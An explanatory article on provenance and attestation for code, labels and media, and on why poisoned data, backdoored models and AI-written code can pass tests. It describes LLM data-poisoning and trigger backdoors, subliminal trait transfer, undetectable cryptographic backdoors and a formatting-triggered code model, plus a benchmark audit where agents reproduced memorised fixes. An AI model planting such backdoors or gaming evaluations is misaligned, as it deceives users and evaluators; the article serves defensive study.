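# Provenance and attestation for AI-generated and third-party code, labels and media

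## What do a signature, an attestation and a provenance record say?

Provenance, in computing, is the record of where a file came from and what people or programs have done to it since. It has become a practical concern because few people who build software or train AI models make all the parts themselves. Developers install packages published by strangers. Training data comes from the web, its labels come from contractors or other models, and AI systems now produce code, images, sound and video. Engineers use "artifact" for any file that someone passes on, and "supply chain" for the whole route from its first author to its last user.

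Whoever receives an artifact can test it, but a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to try, and it reveals nothing about who touched the file beforehand. Cryptographers and standards bodies have built a family of tools for that other job. People tend to lump the results together under the word "verified", which hides four separate questions:

- Is the file unchanged since a given moment?
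- Who vouches for it?
- How did its makers produce it?
- Is it correct, or safe to use?

Under certain conditions, signatures, attestations and provenance records can help establish whether a file has changed, who vouches for it and how it was made. None of them shows that the file is correct or safe.

In a hypothetical example, a labelling firm prepares `labels.csv`, a text file of 1,000 rows. Each row holds an email's number and a single character, 1 for spam or 0 for ordinary mail. A company in another country will train a spam filter on the file.

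### From the digest to the log

The firm first runs the file through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long whether the input is a thousand rows or a whole language model. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance, or two inputs that give the same digest. According to the *message digest* entry in NIST's computer-security glossary, changing a single bit of the input yields a completely different digest. Flipping one label in `labels.csv` between 0 and 1 changes exactly one bit in ordinary text encoding, which is about the smallest change anyone could make, and it still produces a different digest.

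A digest helps only if it reaches the company by a route that an attacker does not control. If the firm posts the file and its digest on the same server, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. The firm therefore signs. It holds a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out, and the procedure runs like this:

- The firm computes the digest, `d = Hash(file)`.
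- It computes a signature from the digest and its private key, `s = Sign(private key, d)`.
- The company computes the digest again from its own copy and runs `Verify(public key, d, s)`, which returns yes or no.

EdDSA, one of the approved methods, takes the whole file as its input instead of the digest, but the logic is the same. According to NIST, a successful check supports the conclusions that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. Both conclusions depend on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies it can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the owner's. NIST does not expect the algorithms in this standard to withstand attacks from a large quantum computer.

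A public key is a long number that doesn't show who owns it, so anyone can generate a key pair and claim to be the labelling firm. To prevent this, an organisation called a certification authority checks that the public key belongs to the firm, then signs a certificate, a small file containing the firm's name and public key. The company must already trust the authority's own key, so the checking ends at a key that the company accepts without further proof.

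Authorities make mistakes, and attackers deceive them. The usual remedy is a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove any without detection. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one for the certificates that websites use. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one digest, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Anybody who has the root can check that an entry is in the list without downloading the whole list.

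Suppose the log has seven entries and the company wants to check that its own entry, the fourth, is among them. The log supplies three digests: one for the third entry, one for the first two combined, and one for the last three combined. The company hashes its own entry, combines the result with each of the three digests in turn, and compares the final result with the root. If they match, the entry is in the log. For a log with a million entries, the same proof takes about twenty digests. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's entries, unaltered.

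The logs make a bad certificate visible but, as Laurie and colleagues state, do not prevent one from being issued. The owner of a name has to watch the log and notice an entry that nobody ordered. A dishonest log can also show one list to the company and a different one to everybody else, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party.

The same mechanism works for statements about any artifact. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks a signed statement against its registration policy, records it and returns a receipt that the company can later verify offline. If the labelling firm registers its statement on `labels.csv`, it cannot quietly withdraw the statement later. Birkholz and colleagues claim only that this arrangement provides accountability. A dishonest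 or hacked issuer can still register a false statement.

### From a bare signature to a stated claim

So far the company knows that the firm signed the file, but not, for example, whether the firm wrote the labels, checked someone else's or only forwarded them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users) treats a bare signature as a single bit of information, whose meaning the two sides have to agree on separately. With an attestation, the company doesn't have to guess what the signature means, because the signer writes out the claim and signs it together with the file's digest.

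The most common layout comes from in-toto, a framework for checkable claims about the steps of a supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, with the signature that goes around the statement, the firm's attestation would contain:

- the subject: the digest of `labels.csv` and, if the firm likes, the file's name
- the type of claim: an identifier for "labelling record", so that software can tell it from a virus scan or a licence notice
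- the claim: three people labelled each message in March, under version 2 of the instructions, and the majority decided
- the signature: made with the firm's private key over all of the above

Only the digest ties the claim to the file. The attestation still applies if the company renames `labels.csv`, but not if it changes one character inside the file. A statement may list several digests made with different hash functions. Under the in-toto rules, a match on any one of them counts, so the two parties have to agree beforehand on which functions they accept. If they accept an old, broken function, listing a strong digest as well gives no protection.

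In this scheme, a provenance record is an attestation about an artifact's origin. SLSA defines provenance as verifiable information on where, when and how someone produced an artifact. For software, the build platform (the service that turns source code into the package users install) usually writes the record, which lists the source, the settings that the user supplied and the other components that the build fetched. The specification describes the list of fetched components as a best effort and states that the reader trusts the platform to have filled in the record correctly.

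That last point also applies to the labels. If the firm saved money by having a language model do the work and then wrote "three people" in the attestation, every cryptographic check would still succeed. The signature establishes that the firm made the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on the firm.

"Attestation" also has an older meaning in hardware security, where a chip signs measurements of the machine it sits in and a remote party checks them. Having two meanings causes confusion. Birkholz and colleagues quote US government definitions of both and advise writers to specify which one they intend. For software, Sigstore supplies tools for signing and logging. For photographs, sound and video, the C2PA format packs signed claims of origin and editing into a manifest. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal hidden in the content itself that a detector can find later.

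### One flipped label

Row 417 of `labels.csv` is a spam message with the label 1. Somebody changes it to 0.

If an attacker alters the file after the firm signs it, for example on the server from which the company downloads it, the digest the company computes will differ from the one the firm signed, and the signature check will fail. The attacker could sign the altered file with their own key, but the certificate would then carry the wrong name, and a company that checks names as well as signatures would notice. A failed check does not show which row changed or why. A harmless program that re-saves the file with different line endings causes the same failure.

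The change can also come before signing, if an annotator presses the wrong key or an intruder edits the firm's database. The firm, unaware of the change, then computes the file's digest and signs it.

| Tool | What it helps to establish | Flip after signing | Flip before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest from the firm | The file is unchanged | Does not match | Matches |
| Signature | The file is unchanged; the key holder vouches for it | Fails | Succeeds |
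| Certificate | The key belongs to the firm | Valid, since it covers only the key | Valid |
| Log entry | The firm published its statement | Present, but for the original digest | Present |
| Attestation with provenance | The firm's account of how it made the file | Does not match the file | Matches |
| Reading the emails | The labels are right | Shows the error, if the reader gets to row 417 | Shows the error, if the reader gets to row 417 |

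Nothing in the right-hand column is a malfunction. The file is the one the firm signed and the key is the firm's, but the label is still wrong. Someone has to compare the emails with the labels to find the error, which is slow. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 rows has a 5% chance of including row 417. For a 95% chance, the company would have to read 950 rows.

Signing earlier helps a little. If each annotator signed each batch on finishing it, an intruder in the firm's database could no longer change a label unnoticed. But labels the annotator got wrong, by mistake or for a bribe, would still pass, because a signature, however early, only reveals changes made after it.

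Birkholz and colleagues point out that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information to be unreliable, because revoking one small item is often too hard. They also note that a signature may fail only because it has expired, even though nothing is wrong with the file.

Deliberately flipping labels is a form of data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. One possible aim is a backdoor, behaviour planted in a model or program that appears only when a chosen input is present.

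### Where alteration happens

The spam labels had two weak points, the firm's database and the download server. Real supply chains have more, and SLSA lists known examples for most of those in software.

At the source stage, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added a change that sent money to themself. At the build stage, attackers got into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and installed an implant that inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so the product was compromised even though the source code looked clean. At the storage stage, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location from which Codecov's users download. At the delivery stage, a researcher ran mirrors (copies of popular package registries) that could have served malicious packages. At the point of use, someone uploaded a malicious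 package with a name close to that of Browserify, a JavaScript tool, and waited for users to choose it by mistake.

Labels and media have the same weak points as code. For labels, the annotator corresponds to the contractor, and the script that merges three annotators' votes corresponds to the build platform. For media, a photographer can stage a scene, an editor can alter the picture, and a website can swap the file. Someone can also use a genuine photograph with a false caption, and a digest check won't detect this because the file hasn't changed.

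Signatures work best against tampering in storage and delivery, after an honest maker has signed. Against earlier attacks, provenance helps mainly by exposing an unexpected origin. According to the SLSA specification, a provenance record would have shown that the Codecov file did not come from the expected build. That is plausible, but it is SLSA's assessment of itself, untested in the actual attack, and it assumes that users would have checked the record. SLSA offers little protection against a maker who intends harm from the start. The specification gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious, and states that SLSA has no solution for closed-source software of that sort. SLSA also does not show whether the developers wrote good code.

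AI systems now do much of the work that annotators, contractors and photographers did. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes coding agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to edit code repositories, run tests and build firmware. When a company signs an agent's change, the signature identifies the company's key but does not show that a person read the change.

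Automated systems are consumers too. A training job takes in every row of `labels.csv` without anybody looking at row 417, and an agent that installs a package may run it before a person has seen its name. A person might notice that the name is misspelt, but an automated system applies only the checks its builders gave it. If it checks only whether the signature verifies, it accepts a valid signature in place of a quality review that nobody did.

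Koch proposes a rule for what each piece of evidence may count towards. A signed build record may count as evidence of how a build ran, and a test result as evidence for the property tested, but neither may count as a person's approval or as proof that the software meets its requirements. His paper presents a design and a reference implementation, with no results from production use. The distinction holds regardless of how well the design works, because an authentic log of an agent's work can be bound to the wrong version of the code or accurately record a test that is irrelevant to the claim.

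## Why can a model trained on corrupted labels or poisoned data still score well?

The company that bought `labels.csv` trains its spam filter and tests it using the usual measure, accuracy. The company runs the filter on a test set, a batch of labelled emails kept out of training, and divides the number of answers that match the labels by the number of emails. A filter that matches 980 of 1,000 labels scores 98%.

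An email filter's test score is useful only if the test labels are right and the test emails resemble the mail the filter will later receive. If either condition fails, a filter trained on corrupted data can score as well as one trained on clean data, or better.

### Errors that the test set shares

Suppose the labelling firm told annotators to treat every parcel-delivery notice as ordinary mail, and they labelled both the training and test data this way. The test set has 1,000 emails, including 50 fake parcel notices that should have been labelled spam. A filter that has learned the firm's rule lets all 50 through and scores 100% because it agrees with every label, although it is right about only 950 emails. A filter that is always right disagrees with 50 labels and scores 95%, so a company that chooses by score would choose the worse filter.

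The distortion is easy to calculate when there are only two labels. Let `e` be the share of test labels that are wrong, and `s` the share of those wrong labels that the model reproduces. The score is accurate on correctly labelled emails. On the mislabelled ones, the model is marked correct on `e·s` of the test set but is actually correct on `e·(1 − s)`. The score therefore exceeds the true accuracy by `e·(2s − 1)`. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the score can be anywhere from 5 points too low to 5 points too high, and a comparison between two models can be off by up to 10 points.

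Random errors do less harm because nothing in an email indicates that the annotator misclicked, so a good model rarely reproduces the mistake. But a model can learn errors that follow a rule, whether the rule came from careless instructions or from someone who deliberately flipped labels before the company split the file into training and test sets.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten datasets commonly used to compare models on images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a program to select which examples to check. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label, and the program flagged the examples where these estimates disagreed most with the given label. Five paid workers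 then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was judged. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

The workers confirmed about half of the flagged cases. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). They found 2,916 errors among the 50,000 labels, just under 6%, in the validation set of ImageNet (a large photo collection), which researchers used as a test set. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged. However, "error" is used loosely here. Most workers agreed on the program's alternative label in only 1,428 of the ImageNet cases. In the rest, they disagreed with each other, saw both objects in the picture,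 or saw neither.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the full benchmarks. On the mislabelled examples, however, larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. This is the parcel-notice effect in real data. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18, a small image model, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the prevalence of mislabelled examples rose by just 6%. The counts describe the test sets as of 2021, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the year.

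### Triggers that random tests miss

Now suppose every test label is correct, but an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model pass any email containing a certain string of characters as ordinary mail. If a fraction `p` of emails contains the string, the probability that `n` independently drawn test emails all lack it is `(1 − p)^n`. For `p` = 1/100,000 and `n` = 10,000, that is about 90%. The company needs about `3/p` test emails, or 300,000 in this case, to have a 95% chance of including the string at least once.

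Even if the test set included an email with the string, testers could still miss the backdoor. A filter with 98% accuracy makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 emails, and the backdoor would add one more that looks like the others.

Even this calculation is too favorable to the company, because the attacker chooses `p`. There are 36^10 strings of ten letters and digits, about 3.7 quadrillion, so a randomly chosen one will practically never appear in ordinary mail, but the attacker puts it in every message they send. The company measures average accuracy over the mail it collected, which includes none of the attacker's messages.

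*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to plant a hidden behavior in a larger model. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe because they train on more text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the standard runs, each model received about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of up to 1,000 characters of normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write normally until it sees the trigger and then produce gibberish.

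The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible damage, and the poisoned models ended training with rises above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1% of the data, which at this scale would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

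They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. On standard language benchmarks, the poisoned model did about as well as one fine-tuned without poison. Phrases similar to the trigger usually did not activate the backdoor, so a tester who guessed almost the right trigger would usually miss it.

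Headlines about "250 documents" tend to leave out the result's limits. Printing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and we don't yet know whether subtler ones need more data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. But one person could write 250 web pages, and accuracy scores would not reveal them.

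*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how hospitals should supervise these models, cites a study in which small amounts of medical misinformation in the training data could increase harmful outputs while the corrupted models still performed well on common benchmarks. The review concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot serve as the main safety signal. It recommends testing models against deliberate misinformation and checking their answers against biomedical knowledge bases. Models that write code can likewise score well while producing insecure programs.

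### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases a patient reader could find the bad rows, because the email has the wrong label or the document ends in gibberish. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect that reading the data does not reveal. It concerns distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

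van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. It runs as follows:

- The experimenters instruct the teacher to love some animal, say pandas, and to think about it all the time.
- They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and delete every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
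- They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts from the same underlying model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about pandas.
- They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student whose teacher had no such instruction.

In many cases, the students named their teacher's animal more often than the controls did. The effect was stronger for politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda teacher's number sequences from control sequences, but it did barely better than guessing (0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is chance). A more powerful classifier might do better, but a human reviewer won't spot the difference.

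The effect was also inconsistent. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals. Traits transferred more weakly through chess moves than through numbers, and Ministral showed almost no effect. The Qwen students with animal traits gave a clean one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%. A broad enough test would therefore have revealed something odd, though perhaps not the cause.

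A sharper challenge came from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, subliminal learning was weak at very low ranks, strengthened as the rank increased, then weakened again. It vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's question. They fine-tuned one student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen.

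Nief and colleagues conclude that this channel is fragile, which seems right for an attacker who wants reliable results. But the system prompt behaves like a trigger, so a tester who evaluates the student under a different prompt from the one used in training may see no effect. The successful reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute, because it also used LoRA, at rank 8. The original GPT-4.1 experiments are also hard to repeat, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked and, according to van der Weijden and colleagues, no longer offers it for those models.

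Researchers disagree about the mechanism too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several hypotheses, including that raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises that of others, and that the signal lies in a few tokens on which teacher and student would differ. It also notes that most experiments give the teacher its trait by prompting it or directly changing its internal activity, and few do so through training. A developer who distils from a model with an unnoticed flaw is in a different position, because the flaw came from training and nobody knows what to test for.

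Testing a student only for its teacher's own trait may miss related changes. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with one preference, such as the colour emerald, often became more likely to give related answers. Filtering ordinary prose for content has not fully prevented transfer either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had models paraphrase text and filtered out anything related to the trait. Two of five animal preferences still transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. No human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, so some meaning may have got past the filters. Those experiments, like most of the replies, involved harmless preferences, and it is unknown how well dangerous traits transfer through filtered prose.

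### A backdoor that no feasible test can find

The tests so far failed because they were random or targeted the wrong place. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a cleverer test would not always succeed.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest firm returns a model `h` and keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the firm can take any application `x` and compute a slightly altered one, `x'`, on which `h` gives the opposite answer. It might change only the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish `h` from a model that an honest firm would have trained. (Feasible here means polynomial time: the work grows no faster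 than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the bank may inspect.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography rests on the same assumption. Using the digital signatures described in the previous section, the firm adds a small component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. The bank cannot feasibly forge a signature, so it cannot feasibly find an application on which the altered model differs from the original, and the two score the same on any test set it could assemble. Seeing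 some applications that trigger the backdoor does not help the bank make new ones. A bank that can read the model's internals might notice the added component, which this construction does not hide.

The second result holds even if the bank has every weight and all the training data, but it covers only certain training methods. The main one is Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

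`h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) ) )`

The `gᵢ` and `bᵢ` are random numbers that the trainer draws at the start, and only the `wᵢ` come from the data. A dishonest firm runs this method faithfully on the right data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding the key to `x` moves every value inside a cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole sum. The bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the rigged random numbers from properly drawn ones. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard in the worst case and already use them as a basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

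Neither result shows that anyone has done this to a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction for networks with one hidden layer of random features a proof of concept. Such networks are far simpler than commercial ones, which undergo long training after their random start. The construction also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain the key. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a single backdoor could be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy.

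### Finding the damage, or doing without finding it

What helps depends on which kind of corruption is present, and on whether the stranger supplied the data or the finished model.

The remedy for shared label errors is a clean audit sample. The company draws test emails at random and has different people label them under different instructions. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 59 emails has a 95% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 400 would show the error rate to within about two percentage points. Independent labeling matters more than sample size, because auditors who follow the parcel-notice rule will confirm all 50 mistakes. The program that Northcutt and colleagues used often cut the number of examples people had to check by as much as 90%, but it would miss such mistakes too. It flags a label only when a model's prediction differs from it, and a model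 that has fully learned a wrong rule will predict the same wrong label.

A random audit is very unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a large training set. If the ordinary documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment were as long as the poisoned ones, an auditor would need to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 that were poisoned.

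Trigger search, also called trigger inversion, uses a program to look for inputs that make the trained model misbehave and to try to reconstruct the rule behind them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about this method when the attacker controls only the labels of the training examples. To plant a backdoor that way, the attacker needs a training procedure that picks up the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's model won't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work.

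Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggers, a Qwen model applied the rule to new sequences with 91% accuracy, and the defender's model recovered the rule with the same accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's model reached 51% accuracy and the defender's 48%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's model had memorised much of its training data without learning the rule.

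This does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because Kaneko's argument excludes their attacks, in which a dishonest firm writes to the weights or rigs the random numbers. It also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has specially optimised against a secret key. The argument leaves open how the defender gets labelled examples, which having the weights does not by itself supply. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-search program, PICCOLO, on backdoors that fire only when all of a set of secret strings appear. With one or two strings, the defender did as well using PICCOLO as using perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. Kaneko also gave the search a large advantage by supplying the exact sentence that the backdoor was supposed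 to produce, whereas a defender seldom knows whether to look for an insult, an approved loan or a leaked file.

Influence methods start from a bad output and estimate which training examples contributed most to it. They suit the parcel-notice case, where somebody finds a fake notice in an inbox and wants to know which rows led the filter to accept it. They can't help find a trigger that nobody has seen yet, and they require the training data. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a model's weights do not link back to its training data by default, so the link has to come from records that somebody kept.

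Defenders can also weaken a backdoor without finding it. Further training on clean data did so in the language-switching experiment of Souly and colleagues, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker who builds the model can prevent this. The attacker can add one layer to any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training by gradient descent does not change it. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the weights do not change. Another approach is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers, which cancels any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that relies on a larger change.

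The remaining option for a model from an untrusted trainer is to check the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure. Their second construction tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that covers only the code and data would not detect it. The client must also supply the random numbers, have the trainer prove it sampled them honestly, or get them from a group of servers of which at least one is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The client must also be able to specify the procedure in advance, which a bank that hired the trainer for its expertise usually cannot do.

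## What do tests, scanners and proofs reveal about AI-written or poisoned code?

People who receive code can check it in more ways than they can check a model's weights. Programmers can read it, run it, scan it with other programs and, with enough effort, prove things about it. Most begin with a test suite, a set of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

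Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant for a function that lets users download files from the folder `/srv/files`, and the assistant writes this in Python:

```python
def download(name):
    path = "/srv/files/" + name
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The developer tests it on a PDF, a file in a subfolder, an empty file and a missing file, which should produce an error. All four tests pass. A coverage tool, which counts the lines the tests execute, reports 100%.

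Then a user asks for `../../etc/passwd`. In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", so the server goes from `/srv/files` to `/srv`, then to the top of the disk, and returns `/etc/passwd`, its list of accounts. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of programming flaw.

The four tests were correct, but they covered only four names. Security requires that no name make the function return a file outside the folder. Even four million passing tests wouldn't prove that, because a single untested name could still do it. As with the spam filter's hidden trigger, trying more names at random would hardly help, but a tester who has heard of path traversal needs only one extra test.

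### Scoring function and security separately

Researchers usually grade AI-written code by pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first attempt passes the functional tests. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field's datasets, reports that there is no accepted equivalent for security. The closest is a benchmark that runs two sets of tests on the same solution.

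Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built such a benchmark, SusVibes, from human programmers' mistakes. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to an AI agent and accepting the result with little review.) They searched open-source Python projects for changes that fixed a security flaw and also added tests for it. For each change, they took the version before the fix, had one AI agent delete the flawed feature, and had another write a request for that feature without security guidance. The agent being tested then writes the feature. Separate sets of human-written tests check whether it works and whether it has the old flaw. SusVibes has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types, with an average of 67 functional tests per task but only 3.5 security tests.

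Zhao and colleagues ran four language models in three harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. A solution counted as secure only if it passed both sets of tests. The best performer on function, Claude 4 Sonnet in a harness called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%. (Nong and colleagues quote 61% and 10.5%, which come from the paper's first version.)

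Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tests newer commercial agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits when the agents score badly, though its approach comes from SusVibes, an academic benchmark. The first row of the table is from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest are from Endor Labs.

| Harness and model | Tested | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
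|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The result in the last row (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*) is much better than any from 2025. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, came just behind (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still failed the security tests.

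Small differences in the table mean little. When Endor Labs ran the first pair itself, it got 55.3% and 7.8%. The harness also affects scores. Compagna (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 19.0% for security in Claude Code, and Endor Labs later measured 29% in Cursor.

Some of the scores were also wrong at first. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit that cut the security score of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%. The auditors confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the leaderboard. In 137 of them, the model had reproduced the project's real fix from memory, sometimes including long comments word for word. The scoring rule was faulty too, because it compared the number of failed tests with an allowance. On a task from the image library Pillow, the allowance was three, so a solution with two failures passed even though one of them was the task's only security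 test.

The 57% figure can't be generalized to all AI-written code, because SusVibes consists entirely of features that a human programmer got wrong the first time. The human score for first attempts is therefore zero by construction. Nong and colleagues cite another study in which 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches that agents wrote for reported issues were vulnerable. That share rose to 40.7% when an attacker added a suggestion to the issue description. A "secure" result also means only that the code passed a few tests for one old flaw, which don't rule out new ones. Nong and colleagues point out that tests cannot determine whether code has some kinds of flaw, such as weak cryptography or passwords written into the code.

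*BaxBench* found a similar gap without starting from old mistakes. Its 392 tasks pair 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and each requires a complete web back end, the server side of a site or app. The researchers check whether each program works, then attack it with expert-designed exploits. Even for the best model they tested, 62% of solutions were wrong or vulnerable. On average, about half of the working solutions were insecure.

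When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid, its security score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and its functional score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. Training may help more. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that an agent that wrote insecure code was less likely to plan for, implement or test unstated security requirements. Training on examples with explicit planning and testing steps, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the rate of working and secure solutions, including for types of flaw absent from the training data.

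### A code model with a formatting trigger

Nobody trained those models to write insecure code, but an attacker could train one to do so. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract a poisoned model that writes vulnerable code 95% of the time under a stylistic trigger and loses under 5% on functional benchmarks. Nong and colleagues cite both figures, but both need qualifying.

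The trigger is the layout of the code. Many Python programmers use a formatter, a program that rearranges spacing and line breaks by fixed rules without changing what the code does. Tran and colleagues chose one called Yapf. Their attacker never touches the victim's prompt, because the victim's own editor formats the code and then sends it to the model for completion. The attack goes like this:

- The attacker takes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model anyone can download, and fine-tunes it on over 100,000 real scripts in five formatting styles, so that it learns to tell the styles apart.
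- A second round of fine-tuning uses about 20,000 examples for one type of flaw. Half pair Yapf-formatted code with a vulnerable completion, and half pair other code with a secure one.
- The attacker publishes the result on a public site as a secure coding model that respects the developer's style.

Tran and colleagues trained the model but did not release it to unsuspecting users. They repeated the second round for five types of flaw and tested each poisoned model on three sets of Yapf-formatted prompts. They used CodeQL, a code scanner, to classify completions as vulnerable or not.

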